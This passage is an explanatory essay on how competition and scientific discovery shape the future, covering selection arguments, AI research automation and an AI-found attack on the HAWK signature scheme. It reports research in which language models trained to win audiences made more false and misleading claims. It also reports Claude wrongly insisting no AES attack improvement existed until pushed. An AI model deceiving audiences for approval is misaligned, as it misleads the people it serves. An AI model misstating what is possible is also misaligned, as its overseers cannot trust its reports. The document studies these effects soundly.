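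A small difference in growth is enough if it lasts. Suppose one group starts with 1 per cent of a society's resources and grows by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 2 per cent. The ratio of the group's resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year. The group holds half of everything after t years, when

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^t = 1

This gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 471 years. After another 471 years the group holds 99 per cent. If the growth rates are 30 and 20 per cent instead, the group reaches half in about 57 years. Powerful AI might speed up growth a great deal, so a change that would otherwise take centuries could happen within a lifetime.

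The calculation makes the strong assumption that the difference in growth persists. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of the faster group's resources pass to people who live like the majority, perhaps because some children reject their parents' habits. The group then grows by a factor of only 1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197 a year, slightly less than everyone else, and its share never rises above 1 per cent. Everyone else could also copy the faster group, and then the habit would spread but the group's share would stop rising.

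### The rise of agriculture

Selection has already changed how nearly everyone lives. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so farming societies had larger populations. When growing populations brought the two into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years almost everyone was a farmer.

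Early farmers replaced hunter-gatherers even though the farmers were more malnourished and diseased. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band that preferred hunting could continue only until its neighbours wanted the land, and no Stone Age group could have organized a worldwide agreement not to farm.

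Many people chose to plant a field, but nobody chose for the world to become one of farmers. Assadi offers this account as a plausible reading of the evidence, and historians could accept that competition mattered while giving more weight to climate or to people's own preferences. The case doesn't depend on farming having been bad in the long run, and farming did later make cities and modern medicine possible.

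Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could turn out well. Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary, because a society may set up markets or elections on purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count either.

People today may underrate this possibility because they have so much freedom to do things that put them at a disadvantage. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules would probably help their economies. Assadi argues that this freedom might not last, partly because it depends on average wealth being far above what people need to survive. If there is a limit to how much wealth anyone can extract from a fixed stock of resources, population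 growth could eventually bring incomes back down, and people struggling to survive can't act on many principles that leave them worse off.

His other reason is that selection takes time to spread the institutions that work best with a given set of tools, and for two centuries the tools have changed before it could do so. Selection would have enough time at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented.

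### Bostrom on losing what people value

Competition can also change the competitors. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which civilization keeps growing more complex and capable while the things people care about disappear from it. Both involve uploads, which are hypothetical computer copies of human minds made by scanning brains in detail. An upload could copy itself as easily as people now copy files.

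In Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, uploads gradually hand their mental work over to rented modules. An upload that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and makes its decisions. Nobody stops uploads from doing these things themselves, but those that do are less efficient and gradually lose ground. In the end there may be nothing left but modules trading with one another, none of them conscious. Bostrom objects that this society would be rich but have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter just as much.

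In the other future, "all work and no fun", minds are still conscious, but Bostrom imagines them working without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, games, friendship and art presumably spread because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least didn't get in the way, but under different conditions they may be a waste of time.

#### Why the present may be unusual

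A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably do best by donating to sperm banks, but hardly any men try. Bostrom concludes that human nature is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our desires suit conditions that no longer exist. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people who wanted many children, or whose culture told them to have many, would become more common. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a Christian sect opposed to birth control, whose women had an average of nine children, according to a 1953 study.

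Living standards have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. This was possible partly because people want few children and children take so long to grow up. An upload's copies would be adults from the start, and the population could double in days. No economy could keep up, so without limits on copying, average income would fall to about the level at which uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often. Expanding into space wouldn't help for long, because even a civilization spreading at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, and a population that keeps doubling would soon outgrow that.

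One hope is that apparently useless activities survive because they advertise hidden qualities. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke may likewise reveal a person's qualities. Bostrom has several doubts. Much display in nature helps animals attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads could also hire an auditor to inspect their minds directly, as a lender checks a borrower's bank statements rather than their watch. And some displays aren't worth keeping. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America competed by destroying their own wealth.

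#### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes between a group dying out and becoming a shrinking share of the whole. In the growth example, the majority's share falls from 99 to 50 per cent over 471 years, but its resources grow by 2 per cent a year, so it ends up about 11,000 times as rich as when it started. Once total resources stop growing, however, one group can gain only what another loses. Bostrom thinks that even a shrinking share would be a disaster, because most of the universe's resources would go to something worthless.

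Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect conscious, enjoyable lives, even though people who value such lives could spend their own money on them. More productive rivals might take the property of those who live this way, by force or by influencing the law. Values might also drift over the generations. Finally, a million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each might spend the money on something else, knowing that one contribution makes almost no difference.

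Ely and Szentes's model of self-copying machines starts with a copying error. Bostrom thinks advanced societies could prevent such errors by checking each copy against the original. He worries more about changes that come from learning, adding new abilities or combining modules in new ways, which nobody could fully predict. Selection could also start without a mutation, because some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves.

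Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think either that evolution leads to such futures by default or that it doesn't. For example, modules might work well only with the other modules they grew up with, in which case something like a whole human mind would remain efficient. He argues against being confident that evolution will keep producing better things just because it has so far. That record is weak evidence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligent observers, even if it hardly ever does.

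### Moloch and the two problems it combines

Many people know this worry as "Moloch", from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch was an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* uses the name for the destructive power of modern society. Alexander draws on the poem to ask who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. He writes that thinking of the system as an agent makes it clear how far it is from being one.

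One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so a thousand farms that all pollute earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from the extra pollution, whatever the others do. The polluter can then undercut the rest, who have to switch off their own filters or go out of business.

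Alexander thinks such competitions haven't yet destroyed everything because there are spare resources, physical limits on exploitation, and customers and voters to please. Once technology is advanced enough, he expects coordination to be the only restraint left. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, replies that people who despair at this picture are usually imagining something close to perfect competition, in which anyone who doesn't sacrifice everything they can for an advantage must lose. Most real competition is less extreme than that. Kingdoms, for example, don't reliably expand until they break.

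In a July 2025 talk on the same worry, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that Alexander's essay doesn't adequately separate the question of whether good values can compete from the question of whether people can compete as workers. Carlsmith focuses on values. Parents who are bad at fighting can still hire a security guard to protect their children. Similarly, AI systems might do all the work and win all the contests while still acting on human values. But Carlsmith thinks good values might lose even if getting AI systems to pursue the right goals took no extra effort or resources.

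#### Losses that everyone wants to avoid

The fish farms are in what Carlsmith calls a negative-sum dynamic, competition that leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative. An arms race is another example, and a race to settle space could be a third. Each side might burn huge amounts of material to get there first, though all would prefer to go more slowly and save the material.

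The known solution to such problems is a binding agreement that everyone joins and keeps. This is often very difficult to achieve, but every participant gains from an agreement that works, and better technology may make promises easier to verify. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination will prevent many of these losses.

#### The strategy-stealing assumption

Agreement is much less help if some values give their holders an advantage in competition. Whether they do depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining power and so are at no disadvantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts with a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and an AI system with other goals controls 1 per cent. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99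 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much as the AI, and people as a whole should expect to keep 99 per cent.

A person who wants to fill the universe with happy lives might compete with an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences, and both can wait until the contest is over to build what they ultimately want. Until then they can behave the same way, in which case selection can't favour one goal over the other.

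Carlsmith's main counterexample is agents that value only growth, which he calls "locusts". Suppose that burning an entire galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. The paperclip maker wouldn't do it, because there would be nothing left to make paperclips from, and anyone who wants the galaxy for happy lives has the same reason not to copy the locusts.

They can't make a deal to stop the burning either, because the growth-only agent doesn't see it as a loss. Two countries in an arms race can both gain from disarming, but an agent that enjoys accumulating weapons doesn't want to disarm. Setting an example through restraint is also pointless, because restraint can build trust only with a rival who wants to escape the race. A rival who likes the race will just take advantage of it.

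How much this matters depends partly on physics. If ships soon reach a maximum speed and holding a galaxy takes far fewer resources than seizing it (defence dominance), the growth-only agent gains little from its waste. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that war in space would favour defenders, and he finds their confidence surprising.

#### Other ways the assumption could fail

Growth-only agents are an extreme case, but Carlsmith also lists several more familiar ones. Agents with moral rules may refuse to lie or steal even when their rivals do. The most effective strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would consider bad in itself. Liberal societies have competed well against others for about a century, but Carlsmith considers this a small sample of the possible political systems.

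Agents that care about biological humans have to protect fragile bodies, which their enemies can threaten. Agents that don't mind value drift, unintended change in their aims over time, don't have to devote resources to preventing it. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. Agents that don't stop to reflect may act sooner, even if they are making a mistake by their own standards.

The items on the list are possibilities, and some could work the other way. For example, an honest agent may find allies more easily than a liar. Competitive strength also depends on the environment and the opponent. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, and that three strategies can form a circle in which each beats the next. So the assumption could be false without bad values winning everywhere.

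A universe of agents that pursue only growth might still have some value. These agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and nobody knows whether such intelligence brings consciousness. Carlsmith thinks such a world could still be so bad that restricting competition is worth considering, despite the dangers.

### Whether values could escape selection

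Some people expect sophisticated agents to free their values from competitive pressure entirely. Suppose an agent earns 3 per cent a year on its wealth, spends a third of those returns on enjoyment and reinvests the rest. Its wealth grows by 2 per cent a year, so it slowly falls behind an agent that reinvests everything. A patient agent would notice this, reinvest everything too, and enjoy the proceeds later. Selection would then favour patience but not any particular goal.

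The agent's values have to last through the wait. Assadi thinks AI systems could preserve complex values much better than human societies do, because they needn't age or die, they can protect stored information with error-correcting codes, and their owners might restore an earlier version if a system's goals drifted. Human societies, by contrast, hand over to a new generation every few decades.

On the other hand, guaranteeing that every successor shares one's values takes time and rules out some risky improvements. An agent that is happy for almost any successor to flourish can experiment more freely and send copies further away. Past empires often lost control of their distant colonies, yet some of those colonies became powerful and spread the parent country's language and customs. This advantage has a limit, because an agent whose successors do not resemble it at all has no real descendants.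 Selection might therefore favour an intermediate degree of stability, in which case values would keep changing slowly under competitive pressure.

Patience also helps an agent only if it can eventually stop waiting and enjoy its wealth. If it does so while rivals are still reinvesting everything, it begins to lose its share again. If it keeps waiting forever to avoid that loss, it looks the same from the outside as an agent that values only growth. So the case for decoupling seems to require some later time when agents can hold on to resources with little effort, either because defence is easy or because the competitors have made a lasting agreement.

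### Millidge's argument that competition produces values

Human values came from competition, the same force that the discussion so far has treated as wearing values away. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) makes this point in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of a December 2025 talk. Fierce selection produced creatures who love their friends, so it does not always destroy that kind of love.

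Millidge starts with plankton. Many species coexist, without a single best one replacing the rest, even though they compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere. Improving any one ability brings diminishing gains, and energy used for one ability isn't available for another, so organisms benefit from specializing. Each species also creates opportunities for others. When one becomes very common, its enemies gain by specializing against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares it to people banding together against anyone who is about to take over.

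#### Why cooperation can pay

Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who fight one another, so competition can favour cooperation. A simple game shows when this works. Two agents earn 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, cheating pays more whatever the other does. Now suppose that after each meeting there is a probability w of another, and that each agent cooperates until the other cheats and never does so again afterwards. Continued cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) on average. Cheating from the start earns 5 + w/(1 − w), because the cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later meeting. Cooperation pays more when

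w > 1/2

Millidge argues that many human values help sustain cooperation. Anger moves people to punish cheats, and envy helps stop anyone from becoming too powerful to punish. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice, which they could teach to children. Pets and other animals also show affection and curiosity, which suggests that such drives are not unique to humans. A society of AI systems might develop similar values.

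Millidge expects this only among agents that have roughly equal power, chances for mutual gain, ways to deter cheating, memories of how others have behaved, and the ability to communicate. The agents must also be unable to calculate every consequence of their actions. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because working out the consequences of each theft would be too hard.

AI systems might not meet these conditions. One could become stronger than all the rest put together, though Millidge notes that this is much harder than being stronger than any one of them. AI systems that can read each other's minds might not need values that guard against deceit, and they might merge instead of trading. If each wanted only one thing, like the paperclip maker, they would find fewer bargains than people with many interests do. And a system that could calculate the best moment to betray an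 ally might cooperate for centuries without anything like loyalty.

This last possibility points to a gap in the argument, because cooperation that lasts only while it is useful may look like friendship from outside but lack what people value in friendship. Companies already have reputations and honour their contracts, but hardly anyone would think a world containing only companies was good. It is also uncertain who would belong to the cooperating group. Humans are very good at cooperating with one another, but this has done little to protect pigs. Millidge's condition for cooperation is roughly equal power, so AI systems would have no competitive reason to include people who had nothing left to bargain with.

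### Schmied and the Darwinian honeymoon

A simpler reason for optimism is that life has improved enormously for most people over the past two centuries. Elias Schmied argues in *The Darwinian Honeymoon* (2026) that this is weaker evidence than it seems. At first, a system can often grow most easily by using the agents already there and giving them what they want, which improves their lives. Later, a more efficient way to grow may emerge, and the system's growth would then no longer depend on giving them what they want.

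Schmied gives the example of the chicken. Its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, may have numbered in the tens of millions. People began to domesticate it about seven thousand years ago, and by 1700 there were perhaps a billion chickens. Most lived in small flocks that people fed, sheltered at night and let roam outdoors by day. Judged by numbers and comfort, the species was doing very well. But farmers gave chickens space and sunlight because there was no other way to keep them alive. Vaccines and antibiotics later made it possible to keep birds packed together, added vitamin D replaced sunlight, and breeders produced chickens that grow too fast for their hearts and legs.

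The numbers are rough, and Schmied says that an AI model supplied them and a second copy checked them. Early chickens also led shorter lives than wild junglefowl, and many were bred to fight. But the argument depends only on the general pattern, which is well known.

Its logic is that evidence can't distinguish between two hypotheses if both predict it. To take some invented figures, suppose someone thinks two centuries of progress had a 90 per cent chance of happening if people are going to thrive indefinitely, but only a 10 per cent chance if something will eventually outcompete them. Having seen that progress, they should multiply the odds of thriving by 9. But if people who are going to be outcompeted would usually prosper first, the second figure might be 60 per cent. Then they should multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the same history is much less reassuring.

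Schmied argues that prosperity would tend to come first because a society has to become rich and technically skilled before it can build anything capable of replacing its members. AI could hardly have appeared in thirteenth-century Europe, for example. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, he adds that he is not predicting that AI will outcompete people, let alone that people will share the fate of chickens. People have far more power than chickens ever had, and they can foresee the danger.

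The pattern has exceptions, as Schmied accepts. Mammals took over from the dinosaurs after an asteroid strike, not after a golden age of dinosaurs. Many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers without first benefiting from farming. Progress is still some evidence for optimism, and stronger evidence where people have gained power over their circumstances as well as comfort.

### Language models that compete for an audience

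*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides some direct evidence of how competition affects current AI systems. The two Stanford researchers trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over customers, voters and social media users, and measured how this affected the models' honesty.

For each task, a model wrote two messages based on the same real material: an Amazon description of an electronic product, a congressional candidate's biography, or a news article. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning messages. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for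 testing.

Training usually made the messages more popular. In direct contests between a trained model and its untrained version, a 50 per cent win rate would mean no improvement. After the second kind of training, Llama won about 56 per cent of contests in sales and 55 per cent in elections, and Qwen won about 58 per cent in social media. To check the simulation against reality, El and Zou showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent.

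A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found problems, before and after the second kind of training.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: false or misleading claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
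| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten measures got worse, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another example, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and spread less disinformation.

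The changes look larger as percentages of the starting rate. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189 per cent, which is about three more disinformation posts in every hundred. Some of the paper's headline comparisons also mix the two models. For example, it compares Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

*Moloch's Bargain* shows that market pressure can produce deception even if nobody wants it. The audience rewarded appealing messages, and some of what made them appealing was untrue. It is less clear how much of the change came from training on winning messages in particular. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40 per cent more likely to mislead but sold hardly any better. It would help to compare these models with ones trained on randomly chosen messages, since any further training might weaken a model's existing habits. It is also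 debatable whether populist rhetoric should count as a harm, because it can express what a candidate really thinks.

The simulated customers could not return a product, warn a friend or refuse to buy from the same seller again. Millidge thinks these kinds of memory and reputation make honesty advantageous, so the experiment tested competition without one of its main restraints. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish invented facts. Both models were also far weaker than current ones. A more capable model might find honest ways to persuade, or lies that are harder to detect.

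If every seller's model learns to exaggerate, the sellers gain little advantage over one another and their customers can trust none of them. This dynamic is negative-sum, and rules that bind all sellers can reduce it. American law already prohibits deceptive selling. AI companies can also refuse to do the training, as OpenAI did when El and Zou tried to use its service to fine-tune a model on election material. El and Zou found no similar barrier for sales or social media.

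## Science and technology: discoveries whose effects nobody chose

Competition spreads methods that work, but somebody has to find them first. Science is an undirected force in the sense that researchers choose what to investigate, but not what they find or what their findings make possible.

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin, expecting to get elements close to uranium in weight. Instead they found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. Less than seven years later, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The American government chose to build those bombs, but nobody chose for them to be physically possible, or for physicists to learn about fission a few months before a world war.

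*The Choice Transition* counts science and technology, like markets, among the newer forces that most resemble biological evolution. One similarity is that each step makes possible further steps that nobody needed to foresee.

### Technological determinism

Some people conclude that technology itself drives history, a view critics call technological determinism, usually to dismiss it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) thinks it deserves serious consideration. He treats it as a family of claims that put different weight on two tendencies: technology develops independently of what people want, and it shapes the society that uses it.

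In the strongest version of technological determinism, technology follows its own course and society has to adjust. Karl Marx came close to this view when he expected railways to dissolve India's caste system, which still exists. The historian Thomas Hughes made a weaker claim, that large technical systems gain momentum. An electricity grid is easy to redesign while it serves a few streets, but hard to redesign once factories, regulations and engineers' training all depend on it. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies need particular social arrangements, such as the strict chain of command needed to control an atomic bomb.

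Other scholars, known as constructivists, emphasize how people shape technology. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Someone who studies one factory for five years will mostly see managers, unions and customers arguing about which machines to buy, while someone who compares countries over two centuries will see nearly all of them acquire railways, electricity and modern firearms.

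Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern by military and economic competition. Societies try many technologies and many ways of organizing themselves around them. When one of these makes an army stronger or an economy more productive, neighbours have to copy it or risk losing territory and trade. Often they also have to copy the schools, taxes or factories that the technology depends on. This is selection among whole societies, and it can happen without technology having any will or direction of its own, as long as the societies have rivals.

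Japan could refuse guns for as long as nobody nearby could punish it for doing so. In *AGI and Lock-in*, an analysis of whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) note that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm, presumably because it feared well-equipped foreigners.

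#### Whether societies can refuse a technology

A common objection is that society's demands come first. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example of medicines, which people develop because they want to treat diseases. Demand explains what researchers look for better than it explains what they find. Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, a kind of chest pain, and ended up selling it as Viagra, a treatment for erectile dysfunction.

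A more serious objection is that countries sometimes refuse a technology. Many countries ban cloning human babies, and no one is known to have done it, though a sheep was cloned thirty years ago. Dafoe's mechanism can account for this, because a country gains hardly any power by cloning babies. Refusal is harder when a technology could win wars. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and most major powers signed a treaty against them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme afterwards.

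The belief that a technology is unavoidable can also help make it so. Dotson (2015) studies how people come to hold such beliefs and argues that they are bad for democracy. If voters think nobody could stop a technology, they have little reason to ask for a say in it. This is a good reason to distrust companies that call their own products inevitable. But distrusting them doesn't remove the pressure from rivals, who may go ahead whatever voters believe.

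### Simultaneous invention

Many discoveries also seem not to depend on any particular person. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone is likely to take the next step.

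Stopping one inventor achieves little if others are pursuing the same discovery. Suppose ten equally good teams are working independently. Each would take ten years on average, and its chance of success stays constant over time. The first success will then come after one year on average. If one team gives up, the average rises to 10/9 years, a delay of about six weeks.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries do not show that every discovery is inevitable, however. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used probability models to argue that chance could produce many of these coincidences. Suppose that in each generation an average of one team independently makes any given possible discovery. By the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen, the probabilities are:

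- no team makes it: e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent
- exactly one team makes it: also about 37 per cent
- two or more teams make it: about 26 per cent

In that case, about 42 per cent of the discoveries made would have more than one discoverer. A historian would see many simultaneous inventions, even though that generation would have missed more than a third of what it could have found.

Later generations would probably find much of the rest, but timing can matter a lot. If fission had been discovered in 1948 instead of 1938, it would have come after the Second World War rather than just before it. The evidence therefore supports a limited determinism, in which individuals and governments can often change when a discovery happens and who has it first, but can seldom prevent it for good.

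### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that do good, and grey ones do some harm as well. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. They can't be sure what an invention will do before they make it, and they can't uninvent it afterwards.

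Nuclear weapons turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have known that no such easy method existed until they had done the relevant work. If one had existed, a single angry person could have destroyed a city, and no government could have controlled the supply of glass and metal.

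The lack of black balls so far is only mildly reassuring. If one invention in a thousand is a black ball, the chance of drawing none in a thousand inventions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so a civilization could easily avoid them for that long and still be in great danger. Faster research would also bring the next thousand draws sooner and leave less time to prepare for each.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) connects this dilemma with the "pacing problem", the idea that laws and regulations are increasingly unable to keep up with innovation.

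Researchers can foresee more of what they will discover than Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn suggests. A biologist who sets out to make a virus more contagious has a good idea of what success would mean, and funders can refuse to pay for the work. How dangerous an invention is also depends on what else exists, since a new virus is less dangerous to people who already have a vaccine. For this reason, Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. But if one laboratory holds back, another may make the same discovery, and funders can act only on dangers that somebody has foreseen.

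### What changes when AI does the research

The best public figures on automated research come from the companies that build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of assignments to launch them, and 25 per cent of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at list prices.

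OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks they choose rather than from better agents. For example, suppose agents complete 80 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the overall success rate rises from 24 to 45 per cent without any improvement in the agents. The real agents have certainly improved, but we can't tell exactly how much from the rise alone.

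Tasks that take a few hours are also only a small part of a discovery. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from, and the answers appear in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers working on pretraining, the main stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

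The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described people as still setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue, the part of research that humans have always controlled. They may not control it for long. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas, while others complained that the agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes disagreement among specialists outside the company too. Some expect full automation of AI research, and others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

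If agents did come to choose the questions, people would no longer pick even the starting points of discovery. But whoever ran the agents could have more control over what goes unstudied, because they could tell millions of agents to avoid a topic, which no government could ever do with human scientists.

### The attack on HAWK

A recent discovery in cryptography combined deliberate and undirected elements. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Quantum computers could break most signature schemes now in use if engineers can make them powerful enough, so in 2022 the American standards agency NIST asked for additional replacements. After two rounds of expert review over two years, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to a third round in May 2026.

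HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To forge signatures, an attacker has to recover a hidden transformation between two such grids. Daniël van Gent and HAWK co-designer Ludo Pulles had already shown that knowing a certain extra symmetry of the grid would make this much easier (The Hacker News, *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme*, 2026). But nobody knew whether an attacker could find that symmetry.

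*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher set a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview to look for an attack. The agents could read published research, do calculations and message one another. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One agent rejected the crucial idea too early, but a second found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees.

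Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, show that an attacker on the version of HAWK with size n only has to solve a standard problem, finding the shortest line between two points of a grid, in n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version that the designers offered as a target, the problem has 129 dimensions. The estimated work falls from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and a 96-core server can find a key in under four hours. For the two versions intended for real use, the estimates fall from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Both remain impossible to attack in practice, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended strength.

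Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, so they had weeks to consider it. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, about 17 hours after the announcement according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists the scheme as withdrawn. HAWK's main attraction had been its efficiency, and the designers explained that doubling its parameters would make it uncompetitive, as reported in Xakep's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026).

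People made choices at nearly every stage, including the target, the date of publication and the response. But the symmetry's existence was not up to them, and once it was public, no agreement could restore HAWK's lost strength. Anthropic calls the attack an "expected result", because NIST's process exists to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme. That is fair, and it is the best evidence here that people can steer the effects of discoveries. NIST could not know which candidate would fail or how, but it had arranged for failures to happen when they would do little harm.

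Others could probably have found the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that it extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Earlier that year, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a different attack, which would be far faster if four unproved assumptions about numbers hold. This suggests that HAWK's security might soon have been in doubt even without Anthropic.

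#### Checking as a bottleneck

The HAWK attack was easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic's other result, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, was harder to check. Claude at first insisted that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to push it repeatedly to keep looking. Claude found and refined the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

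Cutting the search from a week to an hour would have shortened the whole job by only about a fifth. Green expects the need for human checking to slow progress for some time, partly because models produce many results that look real but aren't. Computer-checked proofs help, but someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. The need for checking slows dangerous inventions less than theorems, because a person who wants to use a weapon only needs it to work.

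### Whether discovery could come to an end

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe two ways new technologies have changed what societies value. Some technologies favour certain norms. Agriculture, for example, brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. Others change how people communicate, as the printing press did, which helped Protestantism spread. Both kinds of change would stop at technological maturity, when all the major technologies would already exist, so new inventions could no longer upset human plans.

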